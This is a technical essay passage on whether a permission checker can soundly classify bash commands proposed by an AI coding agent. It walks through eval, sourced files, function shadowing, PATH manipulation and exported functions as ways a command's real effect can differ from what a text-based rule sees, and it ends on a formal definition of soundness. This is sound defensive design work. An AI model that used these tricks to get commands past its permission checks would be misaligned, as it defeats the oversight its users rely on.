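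The parse can also depend on conditions outside the script. `./foo` might succeed only if a certain file exists, only in even-numbered seconds, or only if a server replies quickly (Chu suggests testing the network delay to Google). The last line of the script can then be a loop in one run and a syntax error in the next, with no change to its text. Even an imaginary machine that solved the halting problem couldn't work out the parse from the text, which doesn't contain the necessary information. A checker could look for the file itself, but the file might appear or disappear before bash gets to it, and the checker can't determine in advance how quickly a server will reply. This is probably the more common difficulty for a permission check, since a single test for a file, like the earlier one for `notes`, is enough to cause it.

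### When the answer may be "unknown"

The theorem rules out a parser that always finishes, is never wrong, and always gives a definite answer. The proof fails if the parser may sometimes answer "unknown", because D does the opposite of what S predicts, and "unknown" gives it no prediction to contradict.

A parser that always returns "unknown" is also never wrong, so a useful parser has to give a definite answer as often as possible. Morbig's developers didn't want to embed an interpreter, so Morbig handles only top-level aliases and rejects the `mystery` script. Jeannerod and colleagues write that this restriction makes the problem decidable again. That seems right as long as the alias's text is fixed, but the difficulty returns if the text is in a variable whose value M computes.

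Tools that look for bugs can make a different compromise. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) presents SaSh, which simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values and searches for destructive mistakes. It found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts, with no false alarms on the corrected versions. SaSh generally assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly handles their failure. This keeps the number of cases manageable, but SaSh can miss problems as a result. That is reasonable for a bug finder, whose users would otherwise get too many warnings, but a permission check that made the same assumption could approve a command it should have stopped. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring a script while it runs when prior analysis can't establish that it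 is safe.

A checker may also be able to list the possible outcomes of parsing a line. Without any information about `./foo`, it can determine that the last line of the `mystery` script is either a loop that prints two numbers or a syntax error. If the policy allows both, the checker doesn't need to determine which one bash will get, and only has to decide whether `./foo` may run.

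## Code that appears only at run time: eval, sourced files and command substitution

A checker can list both outcomes of the `mystery` script because the script contains all the text that bash might parse. But bash can also take code from a variable, another file or a program's output, and that code may not exist yet when the checker reads the script.

### Two passes through eval

The built-in command `eval` runs its arguments as code. Bash first expands the arguments, as it does for any simple command. Then `eval` joins the resulting strings with spaces, and bash parses the joined string as a new command and runs it in the current shell. The Open Group's *eval*, the POSIX page for the command, has an example that is easy to trace:

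```
foo=10 x=foo
y='$'$x
echo $y            # prints $foo
eval y='$'$x
echo $y            # prints 10
```

The argument of `eval` is identical to the assignment on the second line, but the result is different:

1. Bash parses the `eval` line as a simple command with two words, `eval` and `y='$'$x`. The second word comes after a command name, so it is an argument and not an assignment.
2. Bash expands `$x` to `foo` and removes the single quotes, which had kept the first dollar sign from starting an expansion. The argument is now `y=$foo`.
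3. There is only one argument, so `eval` has nothing to join. Bash parses `y=$foo`, which this time is an assignment.
4. Bash expands `$foo` to `10` and stores it in `y`.

`eval` lets a variable's value add syntax to a command, which bash otherwise prevents. If `x` contains `a && echo b`, then `eval "echo $x"` runs two commands and prints `a` and `b` on separate lines. Filenames can also become code. In a directory whose only `.txt` file is named `salt & pepper.txt`, the command `eval ls *.txt` makes bash run `ls salt` in the background and then look for a program called `pepper.txt`.

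### Constant and unknown arguments

How much a checker can do about `eval` depends on the argument:

```
eval 'ls -l docs'
eval "$(cat setup.txt)"
```

For the first line, the checker can remove the quotes and parse `ls -l docs`, as bash does, then judge the result like any other command. It can do the same for any nested `eval` with a constant argument. For the second line, it can only determine that bash will run `cat` and then some unknown code. Jeannerod and colleagues write that the command that `eval` constructs "cannot be statically known by the parser". That is true in general, but too strong for constant arguments.

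The choice of quotes can determine whether the text that `eval` parses is known before the script runs. In `eval 'echo "$dirs"'`, bash always parses the same text, a single `echo` with one unknown argument. In `eval "echo $dirs"`, bash inserts the value of `dirs` before `eval` parses the text, so the text could contain any commands.

A checker that tracks assignments can handle a few more cases. After `x=da`, for example, it can work out that `eval "${x}te"` runs `date`. It then needs to limit how many times it expands `eval`, because after `x='eval "$x"'` the command `eval "$x"` produces itself again each time.

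The checker must also parse the text in the right shell state, which is the state when `eval` runs. This line prints `hi`:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases; alias say=echo; eval 'say hi'
```

Without `eval`, the same line failed because bash parsed `say` before the alias existed. A one-line `bash -c` command can define an alias and use it if the use goes through `eval`.

The built-in `trap` also takes text as code, which bash reads and executes when the shell receives a given signal or reaches a given event, according to GNU. `trap 'echo bye' EXIT` prints `bye` when the shell exits. With `DEBUG` instead of `EXIT`, bash would run the text before every simple command. Bash also evaluates a variable's text as an expression when an arithmetic expression refers to the variable by name, as GNU notes.

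### Sourced files

`source settings.sh`, or `. settings.sh` for short, reads commands from a file and runs them in the current shell. `bash settings.sh` would run them in a separate process, which can't change the variables of the shell that started it. A sourced file can change variables, functions, aliases, options and the working directory for everything that follows:

```
source ./settings.sh
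ls docs
```

If `settings.sh` turns on aliases and defines `ls` as an alias for `echo`, the second line prints `docs`. If both commands were on one line, the alias would be defined too late to apply, but a function named `ls` would still take effect, because bash looks up functions only when it runs a command. A checker that can't analyse the file therefore misses the commands in it and can't determine the shell state they leave behind, so it has to treat even a plain `ls docs` afterwards as uncertain.

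A checker can handle a sourced file by reading it and analysing it as part of the script. This works if the checker reads the same text that bash will read later.

If the filename given to `source` contains no slash, bash searches the directories in `PATH`, and outside POSIX mode it tries the current directory only if that search fails. `source settings.sh` may therefore load a different file from the one in the working directory, and that file doesn't need to be executable. According to Bash's release notes, version 5.3 added a `-p` option for giving `source` a different list of directories to search. Writing `./settings.sh` avoids the search, but an earlier `cd` can still change which file the path refers to.

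The contents may also change between the check and the run, and an earlier command in the same script may be what changes them:

```
./make-settings > settings.sh
source ./settings.sh
```

When the checker reads this script, `settings.sh` may not exist, or it may still contain text from last week. The old text is more dangerous, because the checker can analyse it without error and report results for code that bash will never run. The redirection at least shows that the first line writes to the file. `git pull` or `make` could also replace the file without its name appearing in the command.

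Bash can source text that is never in an ordinary file. In `source <(./make-settings)`, bash runs `./make-settings` and lets `source` read its output as if it were a file. This is as hard for a checker to analyze as using `eval` on the output.

### Inside a command substitution

Command substitution is easier to analyse, since the commands inside `$(...)` are part of the text. Take this line, which reports the length of the most recently changed file:

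```
echo "newest: $(wc -l "$(ls -t | head -n 1)")"
```

`ls -t` lists files with the newest first, `head -n 1` keeps the first line, and `wc -l` counts the lines in the file with that name. Bash has to run `wc` to expand the argument of `echo`, and it has to run `ls` and `head` to expand the argument of `wc`. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes expansion and evaluation as mutually recursive for this reason. In its formal model of the shell, the syntax tree of a word can contain a whole command, whose words can contain further commands.

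A checker can follow the same recursion and list every command on the line:

```
ls      -t
head    -n 1
wc      -l   (unknown text)
echo    newest: (unknown text)
```

It gets the names of all four commands, but not the output that bash inserts into the last two. The double quotes keep each output within a single argument. Without them, bash could split it into any number. But even one unknown argument can be an option. If the newest file is named `--help`, `wc` prints its help text instead of counting lines. Writing `wc -l -- "$(...)"` prevents this, since `--` marks the end of the options.

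Checkers that search the text with regular expressions have trouble with nesting. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that a finite-state machine can't recognise nested substitutions, because it has no stack to record how many are still open. Counting parentheses doesn't solve the problem either:

```
echo "$(case x in x) echo hi;; esac)"
```

This prints `hi`. The first closing parenthesis belongs to the `case` construct, so finding the end of the substitution requires a parser for the shell language.

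### Where the output goes

How much damage the unknown output does to an analysis depends on its position. Suppose `note.txt` contains the line `echo a; echo b`:

| Command | What bash prints | What a checker can determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `echo "$(cat note.txt)"` | `echo a; echo b` | one `echo` with one unknown argument |
| `$(cat note.txt)` | `a; echo b` | one simple command, with unknown name and arguments |
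| `eval "$(cat note.txt)"` | `a` and `b`, on separate lines | nothing about the commands from the file |

When the output of a command substitution is an argument to `echo`, `echo` only prints it as text. An unknown argument to `cp` matters more, so whether one is acceptable depends on the program.

In the middle row, bash splits the output into words and takes the first one as the command name. The semicolon is part of the argument `a;`, so there is still only one simple command. But that command could be `eval`. If the file contained `eval echo a; echo b`, the second command in the table would also print `a` and `b` on separate lines. When a checker doesn't know the command name, it therefore has to assume that any code might run, not just one unknown program.

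Shell scripts commonly use `eval` on a program's output. Many startup files, for example, contain `eval "$(dircolors)"`, where `dircolors` prints an assignment that sets the colours `ls` uses. The line is harmless if `dircolors` prints its usual output, but nothing in the line guarantees that.

### Changes in bash 5.2 and 5.3

Although the text inside `$(...)` is fixed, bash parses it twice, first to find where it ends and again when it runs. Before version 5.2, the first parse used separate, ad hoc code that did little more than look for the closing parenthesis. Since 5.2, bash calls its full parser on the contents and then rebuilds the text from the result, which according to Bash's release notes "catches errors much earlier". Consider this line:

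```
if false; then echo $(fi); fi
```

Older versions accept it, because the faulty substitution never runs. Newer ones report a syntax error.

Parsing the text twice caused a problem with aliases. In January 2022, Martijn Dekker tried a test version of 5.2 with the alias `let='let --'` and found that bash replaced `let` in both parses, so the command inside the substitution received `--` twice and failed. Ramey agreed that bash should expand the alias only once, but wrote that either choice of parse would break some scripts. This one only works if bash expands the alias in the first parse:

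```
alias nest='('
echo $( nest echo ok 1 ) )
```

The alias supplies an opening parenthesis, so the substitution ends at the second closing parenthesis and bash prints `ok 1`. If bash doesn't expand the alias until the substitution runs, the substitution ends at the first closing parenthesis and the second causes a syntax error.

Outside POSIX mode, bash generally waits. Ramey (2024) discussed an example by Robert Elz that shows the effect of waiting, in an interactive shell:

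```
foo() { echo hello; X=$(echo goodbye); echo "$X"; }
alias echo='echo say'
foo
```

This prints `hello` and then `say goodbye`. The alias does not affect the two `echo` commands that bash fully parsed when it read the function, but it changes the one inside the substitution.

Bash 5.3, which ADMIN Magazine's *Bash 5.3 Now Available* (2025) reported in July 2025, introduced a second form of command substitution, `${ command; }`. It also inserts the output of a command, but bash runs the command in the current shell instead of a copy:

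```
x=old
echo "$(x=new; echo hi) $x"          # prints hi old
echo "${ x=new; echo hi; } $x"       # prints hi new
```

With `$(...)`, a checker can discard any changes to variables, aliases or options once the substitution ends, and only has to track changes outside the shell, such as files the commands wrote. With the new form, those changes persist, and GNU's *Command Substitution* notes that even an `exit` inside it ends the whole shell. A variant, `${| command; }`, inserts the value of the variable `REPLY` and does not capture the command's output.

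Before bash 5.3 added this syntax, everything that began with `${` was either a variable expansion or an error. Bash 5.2 rejects `${ echo hi; }` as a bad substitution when it tries to run it. A checker written for 5.2 might reasonably ignore it, and would then miss a command that bash 5.3 runs.

### How tools for other languages handle eval

JavaScript's `eval` function has the same basic problem. *JSAI* (Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues, 2014) calls such code "the bane of static analysis" and surveys what an analyser can do about it.

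The simplest way to handle `eval` is to forbid it. JSAI, a JavaScript analyser, outputs a warning if a program might call `eval`. This was a minor limitation in testing, since none of the 28 real-world test programs used it. But those programs included browser add-ons, whose reviewers strongly discourage `eval`, and machine-generated code, which rarely contains it. Earlier research cited in *SEA* (Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2017) found `eval` in wide use in JavaScript. A bash checker that forbids `eval` has to do more than search for the word, because `$(cat note.txt)` can call it too.

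Another strategy is to rewrite the program so that it no longer needs `eval`. TAJS, another JavaScript analyser, does this automatically when it can establish that the argument is constant. In bash, `eval 'ls -l docs'` would become `ls -l docs`. One can sometimes rewrite a computed argument too. For example, `eval y='$'$x` becomes `y=${!x}`, where `${!x}` means the value of the variable whose name is in `x`. The two are equivalent only if `x` contains a variable name. Removing `eval` has an additional risk in bash because it changes when bash parses the text. In the one-line alias example, replacing `eval 'say hi'` with `say hi` would turn a working command into an error.

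An analyser can also assume something about the code and rely on a run-time check to enforce the assumption. For `eval "$(dircolors)"`, it might assume that the output only sets and exports `LS_COLORS`. Its analysis of the rest of the script is then valid as long as the check stops any other output from reaching `eval`. TamiFlex, a tool that Arceri and colleagues discuss, assumes that a program will generate the same code as it did in some test runs. It records that code, analyses the program with it filled in, and warns if a later run generates something else.

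Finally, the analyser can ignore the unknown code at first and extend its analysis when the code appears. Kashyap and colleagues mention a similar method for Java programs that load new classes while running. For bash, this would mean pausing at each `eval` or `source` to analyse the text that is about to run, so the check would no longer be finished before the script starts.

### Bounding the strings that eval can receive

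A checker may be able to approve an `eval` without knowing its exact argument, if every possible argument is acceptable. Abstract interpretation is one way to find a set that contains every possible argument. It runs the program on sets of values instead of single values, and makes the sets larger wherever it can't be precise, so that they never leave out a value that could occur.

For strings, the set can take the form of a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows with characters on them. The set contains every string one can spell by following arrows from the start to an accepting state. Because arrows can form loops, a small diagram can describe infinitely many strings. Arceri and Mastroeni (2019), in *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages*, demonstrate the method on a loop that appends the letter `a` an unknown number of times. A bash version could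 look like this:

```
cmd='echo'
while read -r line; do
    cmd="$cmd a"
done < list.txt
eval "$cmd"
```

The loop runs once for each line in `list.txt`, and the checker doesn't know how many there are. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Before the loop, the only possible value of `cmd` is `echo`.
2. After one round it can also be `echo a`, and after two rounds `echo a a`. Continuing like this would never end.
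3. The analysis therefore replaces the growing set with a larger but simpler one: `echo` followed by any number of copies of ` a`. This step is called widening.
4. Appending ` a` to any string in this set gives another string in the set. Further rounds add nothing new, so the analysis can stop.

Every string that `eval` can receive is a single `echo` command whose arguments are all `a`. The checker can approve the script if it can rule out an alias or function that replaces `echo`.

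If the loop instead contains `cmd="$cmd $line"`, `line` can hold any line of a file, so the possible strings are `echo` followed by any text, including `echo a; date`. The analysis is still correct, but it shows only that any command might run. String analysis can't narrow down text that comes from outside the program unless the program itself restricts that text. If the loop skipped every line except `docs` and `src`, the possible strings would again all be `echo` commands with known arguments.

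After bounding the strings, the checker still has to work out what they do as code. Arceri and Mastroeni leave this step aside, but SEA, a proof of concept by Arceri and colleagues, attempts it. SEA extracts the strings that form valid code from the automaton, builds a program that covers all of them, and analyses that program in the same way as the original. If the loop above built a string of any number of copies of `date;`, the new program would be a loop that runs `date` any number of times. The result is sound, meaning that it covers everything the real code could do, as long as generated code calls `eval` only to a limited depth. If that limit is fixed, SEA may lose soundness for programs that exceed it, though Arceri and colleagues outline a way to avoid this.

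Automata can't count without limit, which is a weakness here as well as in finding the end of a nested substitution. If a script wraps a command in an unknown number of matching parentheses, any automaton that accepts all the possible results also accepts strings whose parentheses don't match. A checker may then refuse a harmless script because of code that the script could never produce.

These methods would probably be harder to apply to bash than to JavaScript. JavaScript programs mostly build strings with the language's own operations, such as joining and slicing, which an analyser can model. Bash scripts often pass text through separate programs such as `sed`, `cut` and `sort`. The analyser would need a model of each program and its options, and without one it would have to assume that the output could be any text.

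## Command names and functions that are resolved at run time

The program can be unknown even when the syntax tree is certain and the command contains no `eval`, sourced file or substitution. Many scripts have a line like this one:

```
$dry cp a b
```

Bash always parses `$dry cp a b` as one simple command with four words. If `dry` is empty, bash copies the file `a` to `b`. If `dry` contains `echo`, bash prints `cp a b` and copies nothing, which lets people test a script before running it for real.

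Bash picks a command's name at run time, after expansion. Under the Open Group's standard, the shell expands the first word that isn't an assignment or a redirection and takes the first resulting string as the name. If nothing is left after expansion, it does the same with the next word.

An unquoted value can supply arguments as well:

```
tool='ls -l'
$tool docs       # runs ls with the arguments -l and docs
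"$tool" docs     # looks for a program named "ls -l"
```

A variable's value can determine how long an assignment lasts. In `dirs=lib $tool`, if `tool` contains `date`, the assignment applies only to that run of `date`. If `tool` is empty, the line has no command name and, according to GNU's manual, the assignment applies to the current shell.

When a variable supplies the command name, its value can be the name of a function or a built-in command, including `eval`, because bash looks those up after it expands variables. It can't be the name of an alias or a keyword, because bash looks for those before expansion. After `tool=if`, for example, the command `$tool` makes bash look for a program called `if`.

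### How bash looks up a name

A literal name such as `ls` still has to go through this lookup. GNU's *Command Search and Execution* gives the order for a name without a slash:

1. A shell function with that name.
2. A command built into bash, such as `cd` or `echo`.
3. A remembered location. Bash keeps a table of the full paths of programs it has already found.
4. The directories in `PATH`, from left to right, until one contains an executable file with that name.
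5. A function named `command_not_found_handle`, if there is one. Bash passes it the name and the arguments. Otherwise bash reports an error.

Because of the last step, even a misspelled name can run code. Because of the third, a checker can search `PATH` correctly and still get the wrong program. Suppose `PATH` lists `~/bin` before `/usr/local/bin`, and only the second directory contains a program called `greet`. After the first call, bash stores the path `/usr/local/bin/greet` in its hash table. If someone then puts another `greet` in `~/bin`, this shell keeps running the old program, while a new shell would run the new one. Assigning to `PATH` clears the table. A script can also add entries to the table directly. After `hash -p /bin/echo ls`, bash runs `/bin/echo` when the script calls `ls`.

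An assignment to `PATH` in front of a command affects the lookup of that same command. In `PATH=./tools greet`, bash searches `./tools`. (The lookup happens after the assignment, unlike the expansion of the arguments.)

In POSIX mode, bash looks for special built-in commands before it looks for functions. GNU's *Special Builtins* lists these commands, which include `eval`, `exec`, `exit`, `export` and `set`. By default, bash treats them like other built-in commands and looks for functions first, so a function named `exit` takes precedence over the built-in `exit`.

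### A function named ls

Here is the simplest case of a familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning:

```
ls() { date; }
ls docs
```

This prints the date. The second line correctly parses as a simple command with the words `ls` and `docs`.

Unlike an alias, the function works even if both commands are on one line, and writing `\ls` doesn't avoid it.

Bash has ways to skip parts of the lookup. `echo` makes a good example, because it exists both as a built-in command and as a program file:

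| Written as | What bash may run |
| --- | --- |
| `echo hi` | an alias, a function, the built-in command, or a file found through `PATH` if the built-in is disabled |
| `\echo hi` | the same, except for an alias |
| `command echo hi` | the built-in command, or a file found through `PATH` |
| `builtin echo hi` | the built-in command, or an error if it is disabled |
| `/bin/echo hi` | the file `/bin/echo`, or a function with that whole name |

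The table assumes that `command` and `builtin` have their usual meanings. Bash looks them up like any other name, so a function called `command` would make the third row wrong. The help page *builtin* recommends `builtin` for functions that wrap a built-in of the same name. `builtin` can't run `ls` because `ls` isn't a built-in.

The function in the last row is easy to miss because GNU's description of the lookup mentions functions only for names without slashes. But GNU's *Shell Functions* allows almost any word as a function name outside POSIX mode, and Bash's notes on POSIX mode list as a difference from the default that functions with slashes in their names can't be run. So `/bin/ls` can be a function too, though it is unlikely to be defined as one by accident. Writing `command /bin/ls` makes Bash skip any such function.

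The Open Group gives opening lines for scripts that may start in an untrusted environment. They remove all aliases with `\unalias -a`, remove any function named `command` with `unset -f command`, and then use `command -p`, which searches a default `PATH`, to put reliable directories first in `PATH`. The second step is dependable in a POSIX shell because the shell looks for the built-in `unset` before it looks for functions, but in bash's default mode `unset` could itself be a function.

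A permission check has to decide how much of this to model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, that normally run without a prompt. Claude Code removes a leading `command` or `builtin` before it compares a command with the user's rules. In manual mode, it prompts if a command sets `PATH`. Anthropic warns that a rule for denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule matches text and the same program can be started in other ways. Approving commands by name is reasonable as long as the names have their usual meanings in the shell that runs them, which something outside the rule has to ensure.

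### Functions change as the script runs

In Greenberg and Blatt's formal model, the shell's state includes a table that maps alias names to strings and a table that maps function names to parsed commands. Defining a function therefore can't change how later lines are parsed, but it can change what they do.

A script may define a function differently in each branch:

```
if test -f notes; then
    show() { ls "$1"; }
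else
    show() { wc -l "$1"; }
fi
show src
```

This version of the `mystery` script defines a function instead of an alias. The last line is now always one simple command, but bash runs `ls` if the file `notes` exists and `wc` if it doesn't. If a script defines a function in one branch only, as in `test -f notes && ls() { date; }`, bash uses the ordinary lookup when that branch doesn't run.

A later definition replaces an earlier one, and this also affects functions that bash has already read:

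```
greet() { echo hello; }
run() { greet; }
greet() { date; }
run
```

This prints the date, because bash looks up `greet` only when `run` calls it. A function can redefine itself. After `greet() { greet() { date; }; echo hello; }`, the first call prints `hello` and the second prints the date.

Whether a function stays available also depends on where its definition runs. Parentheses and `$(...)` run commands in a copy of the shell. According to GNU, changes in the copy can't affect the original, so a function defined there disappears with the copy. A function defined inside bash 5.3's `${ ...; }` stays, because those commands run in the current shell.

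Functions can also reach a new shell from outside:

```
ls() { date; }
export -f ls
bash -c 'ls docs'
```

The second line puts the function in the environment, the list of named strings that every program receives when it starts. The new bash reads the definition from there and prints the date. In October 2014 a user complained to the bug list that bash read functions from the environment even as a restricted shell, a mode that forbids certain operations, although the manual said otherwise. Ramey replied that the manual was wrong. Bash enforces the restrictions only after it has read the environment and the startup files.

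### Why the command string isn't enough

An open session keeps functions as well as aliases. Suppose an agent sends `ls docs` in two sessions but has defined `ls` as a function in only one of them. A classifier that receives only the string must give the same answer both times. If the policy allows listing a directory but forbids what the function does, the classifier will either approve the forbidden function in one session or refuse the harmless listing in the other.

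A program has to query the shell that will run a command to find out which definition of the command's name is in force. `command -V ls` reports whether `ls` is an alias, a function, a built-in or a file, but according to the Open Group's page, most shells can't identify aliases or functions when `command -V` runs in a separate environment.

There are several ways to get some of this information back, and a checker will probably need more than one.

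### Tracking constant variables

A checker can keep a table of variables whose values it knows:

```
tool=date
$tool +%Y
```

After the first line, the table maps `tool` to `date`. On the second line, the checker expands `$tool` as bash would, including word splitting, and gets the argument vector `["date", "+%Y"]`. It then looks up `date` as it would a literal command name.

The checker must remove an entry whenever something it can't follow might change the variable. That includes commands without an equals sign, such as `read tool`. It also has to know which shell makes the change:

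```
tool=echo
echo date | read tool
$tool +%Y
```

Bash normally runs each part of a pipeline in a copy of the shell, so `read` doesn't change `tool` in the original shell, and the last line prints `+%Y`. If a script turns on the `lastpipe` option, bash runs the last part of the pipeline in the current shell, and the script prints the year.

Functions add a further difficulty, because bash uses dynamic scoping: a function sees the local variables of whichever function called it.

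```
tool=echo
run() { $tool +%Y; }
year() { local tool=date; run; }
run        # prints +%Y
year       # prints the year
```

`$tool` appears once in the text but stands for two different commands. A checker that stores only one value per variable gets one of the calls wrong, so a checker needs to follow each call.

Even a plain assignment can fail. If an earlier command in the session made `tool` read-only with the value `echo`, bash reports an error at `tool=date` and keeps the old value. Outside POSIX mode, it can then continue to the next line and run `echo`.

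### Inlining functions

If the definition of a function is in the text, the checker can analyse the body at each call:

```
count() { wc -l "$1"; cd docs; }
count notes.txt
ls
```

The checker sets `$1` to `notes.txt` and finds the commands `wc -l notes.txt` and then `cd docs`. A function with its body in braces runs in the current shell, so the checker keeps the new working directory and determines that `ls` lists `docs`. Bash also allows the body to be in parentheses, in which case `cd` would affect only a subshell, a copy of the current shell, and `ls` would list the original directory.

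Replacing a function call with the function's body doesn't quite reproduce the call. `return` must end only the function, `$1` must get its old value back afterwards, and bash must look up names inside the body when the function is called, as the example with `run` and `greet` showed.

Recursion, in which a function calls itself, is harder:

```
down() { echo "$1"; test "$1" -gt 0 && down $(($1 - 1)); }
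down "$n"
```

This function counts down from `n` to 0. If `n` is known to be 3, the checker can inline four calls. If `n` is unknown, no fixed number of copies is enough, and by default bash sets no limit on the depth of calls. The checker then has to summarise the function, for instance as any number of `echo` and `test` commands, or give up. Jeannerod and colleagues included the use of recursive functions among the questions for their study of Debian scripts, since a tool can reasonably give up on such functions if they are rare.

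Inlining also depends on the definition in the text taking effect. If `readonly -f count` ran earlier in the session, bash rejects the new definition and keeps the old function, so the checker has analysed a body that bash never runs.

### Allowing for every possible definition

When a checker can't determine which definition applies, it can consider every possible definition. For the `show` script, the candidates are `ls src` and `wc -l src`, and the checker can approve the last line if the policy allows both. For the `ls` function that is defined only if `notes` exists, the candidates are `date` and the usual `ls`.

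A simple version ignores order and collects every definition of a name anywhere in the text. This handles the function that redefines itself, since both bodies are in the text. The price is some false alarms, because the collection can include combinations that never occur:

```
if test -f notes; then
    tool=echo; what=hello
else
    tool=ls; what=docs
fi
$tool "$what"
```

Bash can run only `echo hello` or `ls docs`. A checker that keeps a separate set of possible values for each variable also has to consider `echo docs` and `ls hello`. It could track the pairs instead, but ten such choices in a row would give 1,024 combinations.

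The method fails entirely when the checker can't limit the candidates to a finite list. After `read tool`, the command `$tool` could be any function, built-in or program. The same is true of every command name after the script sources a file the checker can't analyse.

### Starting every command in a fresh shell

None of these methods can recover definitions from before the text starts. The harness can remove them by starting a new shell for every command:

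```
env -i PATH=/usr/bin:/bin bash --norc -p -c 'ls docs'
```

`env -i` empties the environment, so bash can't inherit functions or a `BASH_ENV` file. The harness then sets its own `PATH`. Clearing only the variables that change parsing would leave exported functions in place. Bash's `-p` option also keeps it from importing functions and reading most startup files.

`--norc` stops bash from reading `~/.bashrc`. A non-interactive shell doesn't normally read that file, but according to GNU's manual, bash does so if it determines that its standard input is a network connection, as when the remote login program `sshd` starts it. This could happen when an agent works on a remote machine. The harness must also leave out `--login`, which makes even a non-interactive shell read `/etc/profile` and a profile file in the user's home directory.

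With this setup, the checker can follow bash's lookup for `ls docs`. No functions are defined yet, `ls` isn't built in, and the table of remembered command locations is empty, so bash runs the first `ls` it finds in `/usr/bin` or `/bin`.

The drawback is that nothing carries over between commands. An agent that runs `cd src` and then `ls` lists the wrong directory unless the harness records the working directory and passes it on. Python developers often source a file that changes `PATH` to select a project's own version of Python, and a fresh shell loses that change too. The harness can pass on selected variables, but the classifier then has to account for each one.

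A harness that needs a persistent session can instead list the shell's functions, aliases and options before each command. `declare -f` prints every function with its body, and the classifier can treat those definitions as if they came at the start of the text. In bash's default mode, though, an earlier command may have defined a function named `declare`, so the harness has to start listing functions before the agent runs anything and check each command that could redefine `declare`.

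Neither arrangement covers definitions inside the command. The string `ls() { date; }; ls docs` prints the date even in a clean shell, so the checker still has to inline functions. A fresh shell also doesn't control what the directories in `PATH` contain. If the harness adds a project's `tools` directory to the front of `PATH` because the build needs it, an agent that can write to the project can create a file named `ls` there, and the next fresh shell will run that file when a command calls `ls`.

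## What it means for a command classifier to be sound

Approving `ls docs` is safe in a fresh shell with the usual programs, but not if `PATH` starts with a directory that the agent can write to. Any claim that a classifier is sound must therefore specify which shell states it covers.

Call this set of states S, and let P be the set of effects that the policy permits. For a command text c and a state s, Effects(c, s) is everything that could happen when bash runs c starting from s. The classifier is sound for S and P if the following holds for every text c:

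```
if the answer for c is "allow", then
for every state s in S:   Effects(c, s) ⊆ P
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. Effects(c, s) has to cover more than one run, because the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, for example when a script depends on how quickly a server replies.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) gives a similar definition for scripts that AI agents run. It defines an effect as a kind of action, such as writing a file or using the network, paired with its target, such as a path or a host. A policy of this form allows or forbids each effect separately, so it can't allow reading a private file and using the network but forbid doing both in one command.

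The definition restricts only the answer "allow", so a classifier that always asks is sound for every policy and every set of states. It is also useless, because a person has to review every command. Developers want a sound classifier that asks few needless questions. A question is needless if the policy permits the command's effects in every state in S, and a classifier is more precise if it asks fewer such questions. No sound algorithm can avoid them all, because the halting problem is undecidable.

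### Predicting too much

Since no program can always compute the exact effects of a command, a sound classifier predicts a larger set that is easier to compute. This is an over-approximation: it includes everything that can happen and perhaps more. The classifier allows the command only if the policy permits the whole predicted set:

```
Effects(c, s)  ⊆  Predicted(c)  ⊆  P
```

The designer of the analysis must guarantee the left half for every state in S. The classifier checks the right half each time it receives a command. A predicted effect that never happens can cause a needless question but not a wrong approval.

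When the analysis can't narrow down what a piece of code does at all, it predicts the set of all possible effects, or "may do anything". The classifier then has to ask, unless the policy permits everything. Adding harmless effects to "may do anything" still gives "may do anything", so a single unknown program prevents the approval of a whole script.

Metere uses this value for any script that can reach `eval`, and for any program a script starts unless the analyser has also examined that program. The rule for `eval` is safe, but it is imprecise because it applies even to a constant argument, as in `eval 'ls -l docs'`.

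*Defensive Points-To Analysis* gives two reasons why full soundness is hard to achieve in practice: some code can't be analysed, and some languages have features like `eval`. Many useful analysers are not fully sound. *ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) notes that ABash, a static analyser for bash scripts, found bugs in open-source projects but does not guarantee soundness.

### Two ways to remove a directory

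Suppose the policy lets an agent read any file in a project and remove the project's `build` directory, but make no other changes. S contains every state in which a fresh bash starts in the project directory with a clean environment and the usual programs. The project's files may contain anything. The agent proposes this:

```
dir=build
rmdir "$dir"
```

The program `rmdir` removes a directory if it is empty and otherwise reports an error. The analysis goes as follows:

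1. A fresh shell has no read-only variable named `dir`, so the assignment succeeds in every state in S.
2. The quotes prevent word splitting, so the argument vector is always `["rmdir", "build"]`.
3. The predicted effect is the removal of `build`. In some states this won't happen, because `build` doesn't exist or contains files, but the prediction may include too much.
4. The policy permits this effect, so the classifier can allow the command.

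The same answer would be unsound if S also included open sessions in which an earlier command had made `dir` read-only with the value `src`. The assignment would then fail, and bash could go on to remove `src`.

Now suppose the directory's name comes from a file:

```
rmdir "$(cat dir.txt)"
```

The analysis predicts that `cat` reads `dir.txt` and that `rmdir` may remove any one empty directory. The policy doesn't permit this, so the classifier asks. A better analysis wouldn't help, because in some states in S, `dir.txt` contains `src`, and bash can remove `src`. No sound classifier can allow this command for this S and P.

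The checker could read `dir.txt` itself and find the word `build`. That would shrink S to the states in which the file still contains this word, so the approval would be sound only if nothing changes the file before bash reads it. Alternatively, the agent could rewrite the command:

```
dir=$(cat dir.txt)
if [ "$dir" = build ]; then rmdir "$dir"; fi
```

The file can still contain anything, but `rmdir` runs only if the name is `build`. A checker that accounts for the test can allow this version for the original S.

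### Allow rules and deny rules

A classifier must find every command a script could run before allowing it, since any command it misses may be forbidden. Finding one forbidden command is enough to deny the script. A classifier that can parse only half of a script therefore can never soundly allow it, though it may find enough to deny it.

A deny rule has no effect on a command the checker fails to recognize. For example, if a rule denies `rmdir` but the checker misses one, perhaps because the name is in a variable, a classifier that allows whatever no rule forbids will approve the command. Catching every `rmdir` still wouldn't enforce a policy against removing directories, because `make clean` or a Python script may remove them too. Whoever writes a deny list has to think of every way to cause the forbidden effect.

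Whoever writes an allow list only has to understand the commands on it, since the classifier asks for approval of all others. But the classifier still has to find those other commands. In `ls docs; date`, a classifier that looks only at the first word would match a rule for `ls` and approve `date` too.

Deny rules can still save people from answering some questions. But they can't make a classifier sound if it allows everything they don't match.

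### What a soundness claim assumes

A proof that a classifier is sound depends on at least four premises:

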